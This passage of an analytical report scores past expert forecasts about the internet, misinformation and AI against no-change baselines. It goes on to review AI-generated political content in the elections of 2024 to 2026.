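Treating the 2016 shares on trust as probabilities, as in the earlier illustration, gives a Brier score of 0.41 if trust grew, 0.81 if it stayed the same and 0.89 if it fell. Each of the three best measures gives a different result, so a scorer could weight the results equally, which would give the respondents an average of 0.70. That is slightly worse than the 0.67 for equal odds, although "strengthened" was the most popular answer by 20 points.

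For the 2004 statement, the 18% who did not answer have to be excluded. Counting them as doubters would make the split 32% to 68%. Of those who answered, 39% agreed with the prediction and 61% either disagreed with it or challenged it. Challenging the prediction is not quite the same as disagreeing, and excluding the challengers too makes the split 46% to 54%.

| Treatment of the 2004 answers | Agreed | Did not agree | Score if the statement is true | Score if it is false |
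|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-responses count as doubt | 32% | 68% | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Non-responses dropped | 39% | 61% | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Non-responses and challenges dropped | 46% | 54% | 0.58 | 0.42 |

A coin flip scores 0.50, so the same 1,286 questionnaires can look like a fairly confident forecast or a coin flip, depending on how the scorer treats people who gave no clear answer. Whether the scorer judges the statement true or false matters more. With those people excluded, the score is 0.30 if the scorer considers filtering essential to the statement and 0.74 if the scorer looks only at polarization.

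The next table gives the scores for the other canvassing questions, using the rounded shares shown and leaving out non-responses.

| Question and horizon | Shares | Score for each possible outcome | Equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance, 2020 | 36% agreed, 64% disagreed | 0.82 if true, 0.26 if false | 0.50 |
| Intelligence, 2020 | 84% higher, 16% not | 0.05 if higher, 1.41 if not | 0.50 |
| Institutions, 2020 | 73% changed, 27% not | 0.15 if changed, 1.07 if not | 0.50 |
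| Own relationships, 2020 | 88% positive, 12% not | 0.03 if positive, 1.55 if not | 0.50 |
| Tone of debate, 2026 | 42% same, 39% worse, 19% better | 0.52 if the same, 0.58 if worse, 0.98 if better | 0.67 |
| Information environment, 2027 | 51% not improved, 49% improved | 0.48 if not improved, 0.52 if improved | 0.50 |
| Democracy, 2030 | 49% weaker, 33% stronger, 18% same | 0.40 if weaker, 0.72 if stronger, 1.02 if the same | 0.67 |
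| Civic innovation, 2030 | 84% yes, 16% no | 0.05 if yes, 1.41 if no | 0.50 |

Only the tolerance question has a reasonably firm outcome, and the forecast's score of 0.26 on it is better than a coin flip. The most confident votes, on intelligence and relationships, would have scored either very well or very badly, but the outcomes of those questions aren't clear enough to tell which.

The 2017 vote can hardly be wrong, but it is also hardly informative, because its score will be within 0.02 of a coin flip's whatever happens by the summer of 2027. The options also make the outcome hard to judge. In *The Future of Truth and Misinformation Online*, Anderson and Rainie (2017) asked respondents whether changes that reduce the spread of lies would improve the information environment. The share of Americans who visited untrustworthy websites has fallen, but if people moved to apps that researchers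 cannot track, no such change caused the fall. "Not improve" also covers both an environment that stays the same and one that collapses.

Gartner published no probabilities for its three predictions, two of which came true. If they are read as certainties, they score 0, 0 and 2, averaging 0.67, which is worse than the 0.5 it would have scored by giving each a 50% chance. If Gartner had given each an 80% chance, the scores would have been 0.08, 0.08 and 1.28, averaging 0.48.

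### Experts against a no-change baseline

A forecaster who always predicted no change would have done about as well as the experts and consultants on the forecasts with clear verdicts. This forecaster would also have rejected the statement on tolerance and expected detectors to keep lagging behind fakes. Gartner did better than the no-change forecaster would have on legislation but worse on the balance of false and true information. In the deepfake bet, predicting no change meant taking the "no" side, which won.

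The experts did not clearly beat the baseline on the forecasts with mixed verdicts either. On the 2004 statement, the baseline and the 37% who disagreed were both roughly right about filtering, but the baseline missed the rise of polarization in the United States. On trust, suppose a cautious baseline forecaster had given "about the same" a 60% chance and the other two options 20% each. This forecaster would score 0.24 if trust stayed the same, far better than the experts' 0.81, but 1.04 if trust rose or fell, worse than the experts in both cases. Whether the experts or the baseline did better on trust again depends on what trust means.

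The baseline needs no expertise. To improve on it, experts would have to identify the few things that were about to change. In 2004, the rise of polarization was such a change, but more respondents rejected the statement about it than accepted it.

### Too hopeful, too alarmed or too vague?

Five of the 14 forecasts are from before 2016. In four of them the leading answer was hopeful, counting the rejection of the gloomy statement on filtering, and the exception was the forecast on tolerance. None of the four hopeful answers clearly failed, since two are mixed and two cannot be resolved. The verdicts therefore cannot prove the common view that early experts were naive optimists, though Cascio may be right that many of his colleagues had been "simply too optimistic", as he said in 2020.

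Another reading is that experts became too alarmed after 2016. Four of the nine forecasts made from 2016 on had an alarming leading answer: Gartner's on false information and on fakes, and the canvassings on the information environment and on democracy. Two of these four are due. One failed, and the other held up on detection. The leading answers on trust and on civic innovation were hopeful.

Many of the forecasts seem to have been too vague to fail. Three cannot be resolved, and three are mixed largely because their wording combined things that moved differently. The two questions about 2030 are also too vague, which brings the total to eight of 14. Whoever scores the question on democracy will have to decide what its "core aspects" are, and then whether technology or something else changed them. *Many Experts Say Digital Disruption Will Hurt Democracy* (Anderson and Rainie, 2020) reports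 that Judith Donath of Harvard University refused to choose any of the options and wrote two opposite scenarios instead. The question on civic innovation, reported by Elon University, could fail only if nobody did anything that counted as significant.

All four forecasts from Gartner and the bettors have a fairly clear verdict, but only one of the seven canvassing forecasts that are due does. This is because Gartner's predictions named an event, or a quantity that someone could at least estimate, while the canvassing questions mainly asked for written answers, which are harder to score.

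### The best case for the experts

The experts' written answers may show more foresight than their votes. Many warned well before 2016 that people would use the internet to manipulate others. In the canvassing of 2007–08, Bruce Turner, a transport planner, predicted that "bigots and governments spoofing as knowledgeable experts" would make online information suspect. Eight years later, Russian agents posed as ordinary Americans on Facebook and Twitter. Fred Ledley, chair of the company Mygenome, warned in answers published by Pew Research Center that online propaganda would make it hard to tell a small fringe from a real movement. He described the problem well, since browsing records later showed that a small minority sees most false content, while the public thinks it is everywhere.

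The 2016 warnings are the most impressive. Respondents answered between 1 July and 12 August, before the revelations about that year's election. One theme Rainie and colleagues found in the answers was that terrorists and political actors were using people and bots to spread misinformation. Respondents also argued that platforms profited from anger and so had little reason to discourage it. These were specific claims about who would do what and why, and later events largely bore them out.

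The case has limits because a canvassing produces hundreds of written answers, and a few are bound to look prophetic years later. The organisers did not count how many respondents gave each warning, so nobody can compare the good warnings with the bad ones. Some of the same people feared an echo effect, but the evidence for that is weak for most users. Experts foresaw the methods of manipulation better than its reach, since Russian posts made up only a tiny part of what Americans saw in 2016.

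Some experts also judged their own record harshly. Brad Templeton, a former president of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote in 2019 that earlier analysis had underestimated the threats. He added that nobody could easily weigh future threats against future benefits when most of both had yet to be invented.

### Why there is no accuracy rate

These verdicts cannot give a general rate of expert accuracy, because the rate depends on which cases are counted. Leaving out the bet, three of the ten forecasts that are due (30%) held up at least on their main claim. Excluding the mixed and unresolvable cases raises that to three of four (75%). A stricter reading of Gartner's prediction about fakes would lower both figures.

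About a dozen hand-picked forecasts are too few to generalize from, even if every verdict is right. The canvassings asked 33 questions about 2020 alone, and the table includes four of them, chosen because they concern trust, knowledge and social division. Gartner's list also had predictions about chatbots and cryptocurrencies, on which the company may have done better or worse. The forecasts are also not independent, since many of the same people answered several canvassings, and one mistake, such as overlooking emotion, could affect many answers. Scoring all 33 questions would reduce the selection problem but not the dependence between forecasts.

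## Forecasts designed to be scored

The Pew–Elon canvassings left scorers to decide, years later, what each answer had meant. Other researchers ask forecasters to predict the value of a specific measure on a specific date, and they state in advance how they will calculate the error and which simple baselines the forecasters have to beat.

Experts rarely volunteer forecasts that can be scored. In Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his forecasting tournaments, points out that experts like phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. If the event happens, a 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 1.28 and an 80% forecast gets 0.08, so the phrase covers both a bad forecast and a good one. Tetlock thinks prominent experts have little reason to be more exact, because they risk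 losing status if their number is wrong and gain little if it is right.

### Social scientists against simple models

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two tournaments from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Teams of researchers forecast up to 12 monthly measures of American society. Three described mood and life satisfaction, estimated from Twitter posts, and two were support for the Democrats and for the Republicans. Six measured bias, covering attitudes to Asian Americans and African Americans and stereotypes about gender and careers. The last measured political polarization as the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' approval of the president in Gallup polls. This gap is closely related to, but not the same as, the thermometer measure of affective polarization, and the Gallup polls are published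 often enough to forecast it by the month.

Every team received the monthly figures since January 2017, chose which measures to forecast and predicted a value for each future month. The organisers recorded the forecasts publicly before the outcomes were known.

| | First tournament | Second tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Start | May 2020 | November 2020 |
| Months forecast | 12 | 6 |
| Teams | 86 | 120 |
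| Forecasts | 359 | 546 |
| Measures on which the average error was worse than the historical yardstick | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Measures on which scientists significantly beat all three statistical models | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The historical benchmark is the average month-to-month change in the earlier data. A team's score is its average error divided by that benchmark, so a score above 1 is worse than the benchmark. If the approval gap usually moved by two points a month and a team missed by four points on average, its score would be 2. This is a harsh test because the benchmark comes from calmer years and the forecasts were for a pandemic.

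The three statistical models are a fairer comparison, since they forecast the same months from the same data. One predicted that the future would match the historical average. Another started from the latest figure and added random steps, which is close to a no-change baseline. The third extended a straight trend line. None of them used any information about the virus or the election. Even so, the scientists beat all three on only one measure in the first tournament, which concerned gender stereotypes. In the second, they beat all three on five measures, all concerning racial or gender bias.

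The organisers also paid 802 members of the public to forecast from the same data. Overall, the scientists were not significantly more accurate than the public. They did better on four measures, including polarization, but the Forecasting Collaborative found substantial evidence of a real difference only for life satisfaction.

Polarization is the most relevant measure for the older forecasts about the internet. In the first tournament, the scientists did somewhat better on it than the average of the three models. In the second, with more data and only six months to forecast, their errors were about twice as large as the trend line's. The teams tended to underestimate polarization.

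Forecasts that used past data were more accurate than those that relied on theory or intuition alone, which made up about 40% of forecasts in each tournament. In the first tournament, the forecasts without data were no better than the public's. Simple statistical methods beat complicated ones, and adding more variables, such as the expected course of the pandemic, did not help. Teams did better if they included people from several disciplines, people who had published on the subject or people who had entered forecasting tournaments before. Teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Strategy and team traits together explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy, far less than the choice of what to forecast. Measures that had varied more in the past were generally harder to forecast.

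The organisers considered several possible reasons for the scientists' poor forecasts. The teams were volunteers, nobody paid them for accuracy, and a pandemic may be an unfair time to test theories from more stable decades. However, the organisers had picked subjects on which researchers already had theories about the effects of disease or isolation, so those theories could have helped. The pandemic also disrupted the statistical models just as much. The more convincing explanation, which the Forecasting Collaborative also offered, is that social scientists learn to explain how individuals behave in controlled conditions and seldom practise predicting whole societies.

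### Psychologists and the pandemic

Some of the same researchers studied forecasts that psychologists made without being given data. In *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments* (2023), Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues collected 719 statements that psychologists had made in the media early in the pandemic about how people and society would change. Many concerned topics outside the speaker's field and rested on intuition or analogy.

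In spring 2020, researchers asked 717 scientists and 394 other Americans which way a range of social and psychological trends would move, then compared the answers with data from six months and a year later. On average, the scientists did no better than chance and no better than the public. Those who considered themselves experts on a trend were no more accurate than the others.

Six months into the pandemic, the researchers asked people to judge the changes that had already happened, and the scientists still did no better than chance. This result is relevant to the organisers' review of the canvassings in 2020, which relied on experts' impressions of what had changed. If psychologists could not tell the direction of changes they had just lived through, interviews are a poor substitute for measurements.

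The public still expected psychologists to be more accurate than most other groups. One of the researchers told PsyPost, for *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists' accuracy in predicting societal change* (2023), that the scientists had at least been more aware of the uncertainty. That awareness would count in their favour if they had expressed the uncertainty as probabilities, but in most of the media statements they had not.

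### Which interventions reduce hostility

Societal trends have many causes, so experts may do better at predicting the effect of one known cause. Researchers have tested this by asking people to forecast the results of experiments.

Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test on political division, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. They put out an open call for ways to make Americans less hostile to the other party and less tolerant of undemocratic behaviour, received 252 ideas, and tested the 25 most promising on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans in one online experiment. One treatment was a video of friendly contact between people who disagreed, and another corrected false beliefs about what the other side wanted. Twenty-three treatments significantly reduced hostility to the other party, by up to 10.5 points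 on a 100-point scale, but only six reduced support for undemocratic practices and only five reduced support for political violence.

Forecasters had tried to predict these results, with rewards for accuracy. Of the treatments, 92% reduced hostility. According to an earlier working paper from the project, *Megastudy Identifying Successful Interventions to Strengthen Americans' Democratic Attitudes* (2022), academics who study polarization had expected 47% to do so, practitioners who work on the problem directly had expected 56%, and the public had expected 52%.

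Experts were better at telling the treatments apart. *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions* (Chu, Voelkel and colleagues, 2024) compared 14,076 forecasts from 1,181 people with the effects of 25 treatments on three outcomes. Academics and practitioners both outperformed the public. Academics correctly identified more of the treatments that did not work, while practitioners identified more of those that did and were better at picking the best ones. A charity that can afford only one programme might therefore prefer advice from academics, to avoid choosing one that does not work, while a platform that can test 20 ideas cheaply might prefer practitioners, to avoid missing a good one.

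The experts' score also has to be judged against a baseline. Always predicting "no reduction" would have been right for 41 of the 75 effects. Predicting that every treatment would reduce hostility and none would reduce the other two attitudes would have been right for 62, though that rule is easy to choose with hindsight. The experts' pessimism about hostility also has reasonable explanations. The organisers had already rejected nine-tenths of the ideas, and in so large an experiment even a small effect can be statistically significant. Nobody asked the forecasters to predict whether the treatments would work outside a survey.

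Experts more often overestimate effects. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) found that forecasts for 100 research projects overestimated the effects on average. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, but expertise in the particular field did not help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. *When Predicting Climate-Relevant Intervention Effectiveness, Academics Outperform the Public* found that 242 academics predicted the effects of 11 climate interventions better than the public did, but no better than a simple rule of thumb.

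Nobody seems to have run an equally large forecasting contest on interventions against misinformation. The nearest equivalent is *Politicizing mask-wearing*, for which 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how messages in favour of masks would affect Republicans and Democrats. Academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, but all three groups overestimated the messages' effects. Forecasts that fact-checks or media literacy lessons will fix the problem may also be too optimistic, although mask messages are meant to change behaviour and fact-checks are mainly meant to change beliefs.

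### Forecasts of what AI can do

The best-known scored forecasts about AI come from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month exercise in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments on world events. Participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change, first alone and then in groups. They could earn rewards for accuracy and for arguments that made others more accurate.

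Of the 172 questions, 38 now have known outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability that each group had given to what happened on four measures of AI progress:

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
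| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the Olympiad forecasts are scored as answers to a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 1.91 and the experts 1.67, where 2 is the worst possible score. The same people overestimated progress in green technology, so they did not underestimate change in general. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

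Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual did not beat a no-change forecast or a simple extension of the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. AI test scores changed quickly, so a no-change forecast would have been useless for them.

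The superforecasters and the experts both expected too little progress in AI, and the superforecasters were further off. Across the four measures, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

All four misses stem from one surprise, that AI improved faster than expected, so they do not count as separate failures. They also come from a single period of rapid progress, so they cannot show that experts always underestimate technology, and the green technology forecasts are a counterexample to that claim.

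The institute's newer project, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, collects monthly forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public so that researchers can follow how views change. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers. It asked them for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

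A LEAP question from spring 2026 shows how quickly a capability forecast can go out of date. It used a benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which measures the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time. Length is the time a skilled person would need for the task. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

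### Forecasts of what AI will do to society

Capability questions are easy to resolve because somebody runs the test and publishes the score. Questions about society need an agreed measure and usually years of data, and their answers also depend on how people and governments respond.

None of the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament concerns an effect of AI on society. The next group is due in 2030 and includes a question on the share of adults in rich countries who are working or looking for work. LEAP also appears to have resolved no questions about AI's effects on society. Its fourth wave, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, asked about the hiring of junior staff in 2026, 2030 and 2040, but 2026 is not over. The table gives examples from the ninth wave, which ran in May and June 2026 and is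 covered in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| Question | Median expert forecast | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 2050 |
| The US, UK or EU restricts the first release of an AI system on safety grounds | 50% | 2030 |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, if AI progress is slow | $25 billion | 2026 |
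| The same losses, if AI progress is rapid | $31 billion | 2026 |
| At least four of the ten largest economies are authoritarian, if AI progress is rapid | about 25% | 2040 |

The question on cybercrime will have data soonest, and many respondents thought AI-enabled deception would drive the losses. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and another year of growth at the same average rate would bring them to between $26 billion and $27 billion. A result in that range would fall between the experts' two figures, but extrapolating from this baseline would have predicted it too.

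The two figures for cybercrime also show a limit of conditional forecasts. AI progress will be slow, rapid or something in between, and only the forecast for that case can be scored. Nobody will be able to observe the difference between the two figures, which is what experts think rapid AI progress adds. Warnings about deepfakes were also hard to score because they involved an event nobody could observe, but the experts forecasting cybercrime have at least stated their assumptions.

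Precise wording does not remove every dispute. On 12 June 2026, two days after the ninth wave closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Many people would call that a government restricting AI on safety grounds, but it did not count under the forecast's rules because Anthropic had already released the models. The Forecasting Research Institute had written the rule beforehand, so it could immediately say that the suspension did not qualify.

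LEAP has some of the same problems as the canvassings. In its first wave, it asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The institute at first presented the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. This confused a share of experts with a probability. Someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would also be certain that most of the panel would not. Readers pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected the report, according to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

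The eighth wave also included some questions that nobody will be able to score. About 73% of experts said AI would make people better at solving problems over the next 20 years, and 68% said it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. These closely resemble the questions Pew and Elon asked in 2009–10 about intelligence and friendship, which remain unresolved.

Scored forecasts about democracy are now available too, though not specifically about AI's effect on it. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, asks experts for the probability of particular political events. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists the experts' forecasts alongside those from a public forecasting site and from AI systems, and records whether each event has happened.

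### What makes forecasts more accurate

Starting from past data is the forecasting practice with the strongest evidence. It most clearly distinguished good teams from bad ones in the Forecasting Collaborative's tournaments, where simple extrapolation also matched or beat most of the experts' theories. On the resolved questions from 2022, even the combined forecast of all participants did not clearly beat extending the trend.

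Combining forecasts also helps. Taking the median of the 2022 participants' answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast. DellaVigna and Vivalt similarly found that the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions. If one person says 30, another says 50 and the truth is 40, the average is right. If they say 20 and 30 and the truth is 94, the average is still far too low. Forecasts of AI benchmarks mostly erred in the same direction, so a larger panel would not have made them accurate.

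Updating is useful when it brings in new information. In the second tournament of 2020, returning teams could see how their earlier forecasts had turned out and revise them, and their errors for the same six months fell by about a fifth. But new teams that joined in November did just as well, so the gain came from six more months of data and not from seeing their earlier mistakes. When LEAP's panellists were asked again, nine months later, how important AI will be by 2040, experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale, and about three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one level. No one will know before 2040 whether these changes made the forecasts more accurate.

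There is less evidence that a specific question makes the forecaster more accurate. None of these studies gave one group a vague question and another a precise one, which would be hard to do because vague answers can't be scored. Specific questions do reveal errors, and this may improve accuracy later. Teams with tournament experience did better in 2020, and DellaVigna and Vivalt found that a motivated panel of repeat forecasters was more accurate than others, but people who enjoy being scored may simply be better forecasters.

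Organisers can also correct for a bias after they have seen enough outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of how well AI systems forecast, found that such adjustments and averaging both made the systems more accurate, though professional human forecasters still led individual systems on the ranking it cites. Organisers could make the same adjustments for human experts who always expect too little of AI, but they would need a record of resolved questions of the same kind, and none exists yet for AI's effects on society. Records on other subjects may not transfer. In the 2022 tournament, the people who were most accurate on the short-term questions did not share a particular view of the long-term risks, so their scores did little to help the Forecasting Research Institute decide whose long-term forecasts to believe.

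## Expert forecasts about AI and misinformation since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year almost anyone could produce fluent text, lifelike pictures and cloned voices for little or no money. New forecasts about how this would affect public information soon followed, mostly from surveys that resemble the Pew–Elon canvassings more than the scored tournaments.

### Surveys of experts, 2023 to 2026

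In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 1,345 of them rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion came second, at 79%, ahead of AI helping dangerous groups make things such as engineered viruses, at 73%.

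The survey measured how concerned respondents were about each scenario, not how likely they thought it was. Its organisers pointed out that respondents might worry about a scenario because it was likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that the answers cannot show which. A researcher who thought deepfakes had a small chance of wrecking democracy could give the same answer as one who was certain they would be a constant nuisance. The respondents' expertise was also in building AI systems, which is a different skill from predicting how readers and voters will react to their output.

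In 2012, the World Economic Forum's respondents ranked digital misinformation in the lower half of their list of risks. The Forum's January 2024 report ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. They stayed in first place in 2025, according to IISD, a sustainable development think tank. In 2026 they came second, behind "geoeconomic confrontation" (countries using trade, sanctions and investment as weapons), according to TRT World's *Geoeconomic confrontation emerges as top global risk for 2026*.

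These are rankings, so misinformation could have fallen to second place in 2026 simply because trade conflicts had grown. The Forum also asks about the current year, which allows a rough check on the two-year forecasts. FM Magazine's *Misinformation seen as a growing global risk* reports that respondents ranked misinformation first for the two years to 2027 but considered armed conflict and extreme weather likelier to cause a crisis in 2025. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) lists misinformation fifth among the risks for 2026, when the two years that the 2024 respondents had been asked about were over. If misinformation had become the world's most severe risk, it should have been near the top of that list. The questions and respondents differ, but misinformation has ranked higher as a future risk than as a current one.

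Respondents to the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey ranked misinformation fourth and the adverse outcomes of AI fifth among risks over the next ten years (World Economic Forum, 2026). The AI risk rose further between the short-term and long-term lists than any other risk in the survey, which suggests that respondents expect most of the harm from AI to come later in that period.

Elon University has continued canvassing experts without Pew. In early 2025 it asked 301 experts how AI would change 12 human traits and abilities by 2035. More respondents expected harm than benefit for nine of the 12, including trust in widely shared values and norms. The exceptions were curiosity, decision-making and creativity.

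The next canvassing ran from December 2025 to February 2026. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports that the organisers invited more than 4,000 experts and 386 answered at least one question. 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives within ten years. Other questions asked about the time when each respondent expected AI to be significantly more advanced. 56% thought that by then AI would influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions, and 45% thought people would be only a little resilient or not resilient at all. But 13% placed that time 20 to 30 years away, so these two percentages combine forecasts for different decades.

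None of these questions concerned misinformation. In their essays, respondents feared that AI will destroy people's sense of a shared reality, but the executive summary gives no count of how many did. The essays in earlier canvassings were the best evidence of foresight in the series, but the new ones are harder to interpret because some respondents used language models to write them. Of the 197 essayists who said whether they had used one, 26% had done so to some extent. Anderson and Rainie also used language models to help identify the themes.

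| Survey | Answers | What respondents judged | Horizon | What a scorer would lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,345 | Concern about 11 scenarios | 30 years | Any estimate of likelihood |
| World Economic Forum, 2024 | 1,490 | Severity of global risks | 2 and 10 years | A measure of severity |
| World Economic Forum, 2025 | Over 900 | The same | 2 and 10 years | The same |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Over 1,300 | The same | 2 and 10 years | The same |
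| Elon University, 2025 | 301 | Change in 12 human traits | 2035 | A measure of each trait |
| Elon University, 2026 | 386 | AI's influence and people's resilience | Different for each respondent | A date, and a measure of resilience |

Elon University's new questions offer more answers than the 2017 question, but they still ask people to choose among fixed, undefined answers. The 2026 canvassing is as hard to check as a forecast without a date. None of the questions in the table asked for a probability, although AI Impacts asked for probabilities on other subjects, such as when high-level machine intelligence will arrive.

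### The case that the fears were overblown

Some researchers disagreed early. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier (2023) examined three common reasons for alarm about generative AI: that it would increase the amount of misinformation, make it more convincing, and let its producers tailor it to individuals. Altay had led the survey of 150 misinformation researchers described earlier.

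On quantity, they argued that misinformation was already plentiful. Most people see little of it because they don't look for it, they said, and the minority who do already find as much as they want. On quality, they pointed out that forgers had been able to make realistic pictures for decades but had mostly not bothered, since a real photograph with a false caption works well enough. On tailoring, they argued that political messages aimed at particular people have small effects, and that the cost of writing them was never the main obstacle.

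The first argument fits the browsing records, since fewer Americans visited untrustworthy sites even as AI-made ones multiplied. But all three arguments concern content that people come across, so they apply less to deliberately consulting a chatbot, which was still a new habit in 2023.

Simon and his colleagues claimed that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. Their claim is no easier to score than the warnings they were answering, because they gave no date and did not say how large an effect would have proved them wrong. It can be tested only against what happened in the elections that followed.

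### The elections of 2024 and 2025

The first test came in January 2024, when voters in New Hampshire received a call imitating President Joe Biden's voice that told them to save their votes for November. Within days, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in such calls. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) reported that sixteen states also passed laws on AI in elections. According to The American Prospect, officials, platforms and AI developers had prepared for an "AI apocalypse" that year, but it did not happen, and the fakes voters encountered had limited impact.

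Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan studied 78 election deepfakes for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Half of the cases were deceptive, and for these they estimated what the same deception would have cost without AI, for example by hiring an actor or someone skilled with Photoshop. They found that it would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One of the supposed deepfakes was actually a video with a hired actor. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that misinformation spreads because people want it, so making it cheaper to produce changes little.

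The sample contains only cases that journalists had noticed, so it would probably miss a deepfake that circulated in private messages. The cost estimate is for one fake at a time, and a campaign that wanted ten thousand different videos could not have hired an actor for each.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay reviewed the evidence after the 2024 elections and again concluded that it did not justify the level of alarm. They also considered chatbots as a source of information and the fear that people would stop believing genuine material, neither of which was among the three arguments of 2023. They thought politicians who lie and governments that make it harder to vote were more pressing dangers to elections. The "yet" in the title indicates that their conclusion could change.

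The United States held few elections in 2025, but campaigns used AI more boldly. In Virginia, John Reid, the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor, debated an AI version of his opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, after she refused to debate him. In New York, Andrew Cuomo's mayoral campaign posted a deepfake advertisement attacking Zohran Mamdani and soon deleted it. Hashmi and Mamdani both won. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) quotes experts who called this the "tip of the iceberg" and expected far more in 2026.

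### The US midterms of November 2026

The experts who expected more AI in 2026 were right. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 advertisements made or altered with AI by May and 164 by early September, when campaigns had spent just under $80 million on them. By the end of October it had found 289, with spending of $187 million, according to Wright (2026), in *The First AI Slop Election Is Over. The Slop Isn't Going Anywhere*. The project put spending on such advertisements in the whole 2024 cycle at under $50,000. Republican candidates and their allies paid for 82% of the 2026 advertisements and accounted for about $169 million, or 90%, of the spending. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gives the 90% as a share of the advertisements, but it matches the share of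 spending.

The true total is higher. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the project's researchers found the advertisements by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for AI visuals in their own records. All three methods could miss an advertisement that looked ordinary and carried no disclaimer. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclaimer. Even so, the $187 million spent on AI advertisements is less than 2% of the $10.8 billion in total spending that AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising, had projected for the cycle.

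Spending is better evidence of exposure than a count of websites, because a campaign that buys advertising is paying for an audience. Many Americans must have seen these advertisements, which was not true of political deepfakes in 2018 or 2020. The 2026 elections are therefore a much better test of whether such content affects elections.

There is no sign that AI-generated content decided these races. Javaid (2026) notes in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that James Talarico, one of the year's most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. In May, a group called Citizens for Sanity had posted six AI-generated videos mocking him within several days. PolitiFact described the Talarico in the videos as lifelike, though the events shown had never happened. Wright gives two other cases. In North Carolina, Michael Lee, the Republican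 leader of the state Senate, lost to the yoga teacher Jessica Bichler by 53% to 47%, despite an AI advertisement that showed her tied in knots. In Oregon, the governor and a congresswoman won re-election after a Republican candidate's AI video showed them laughing at a Satanic altar.

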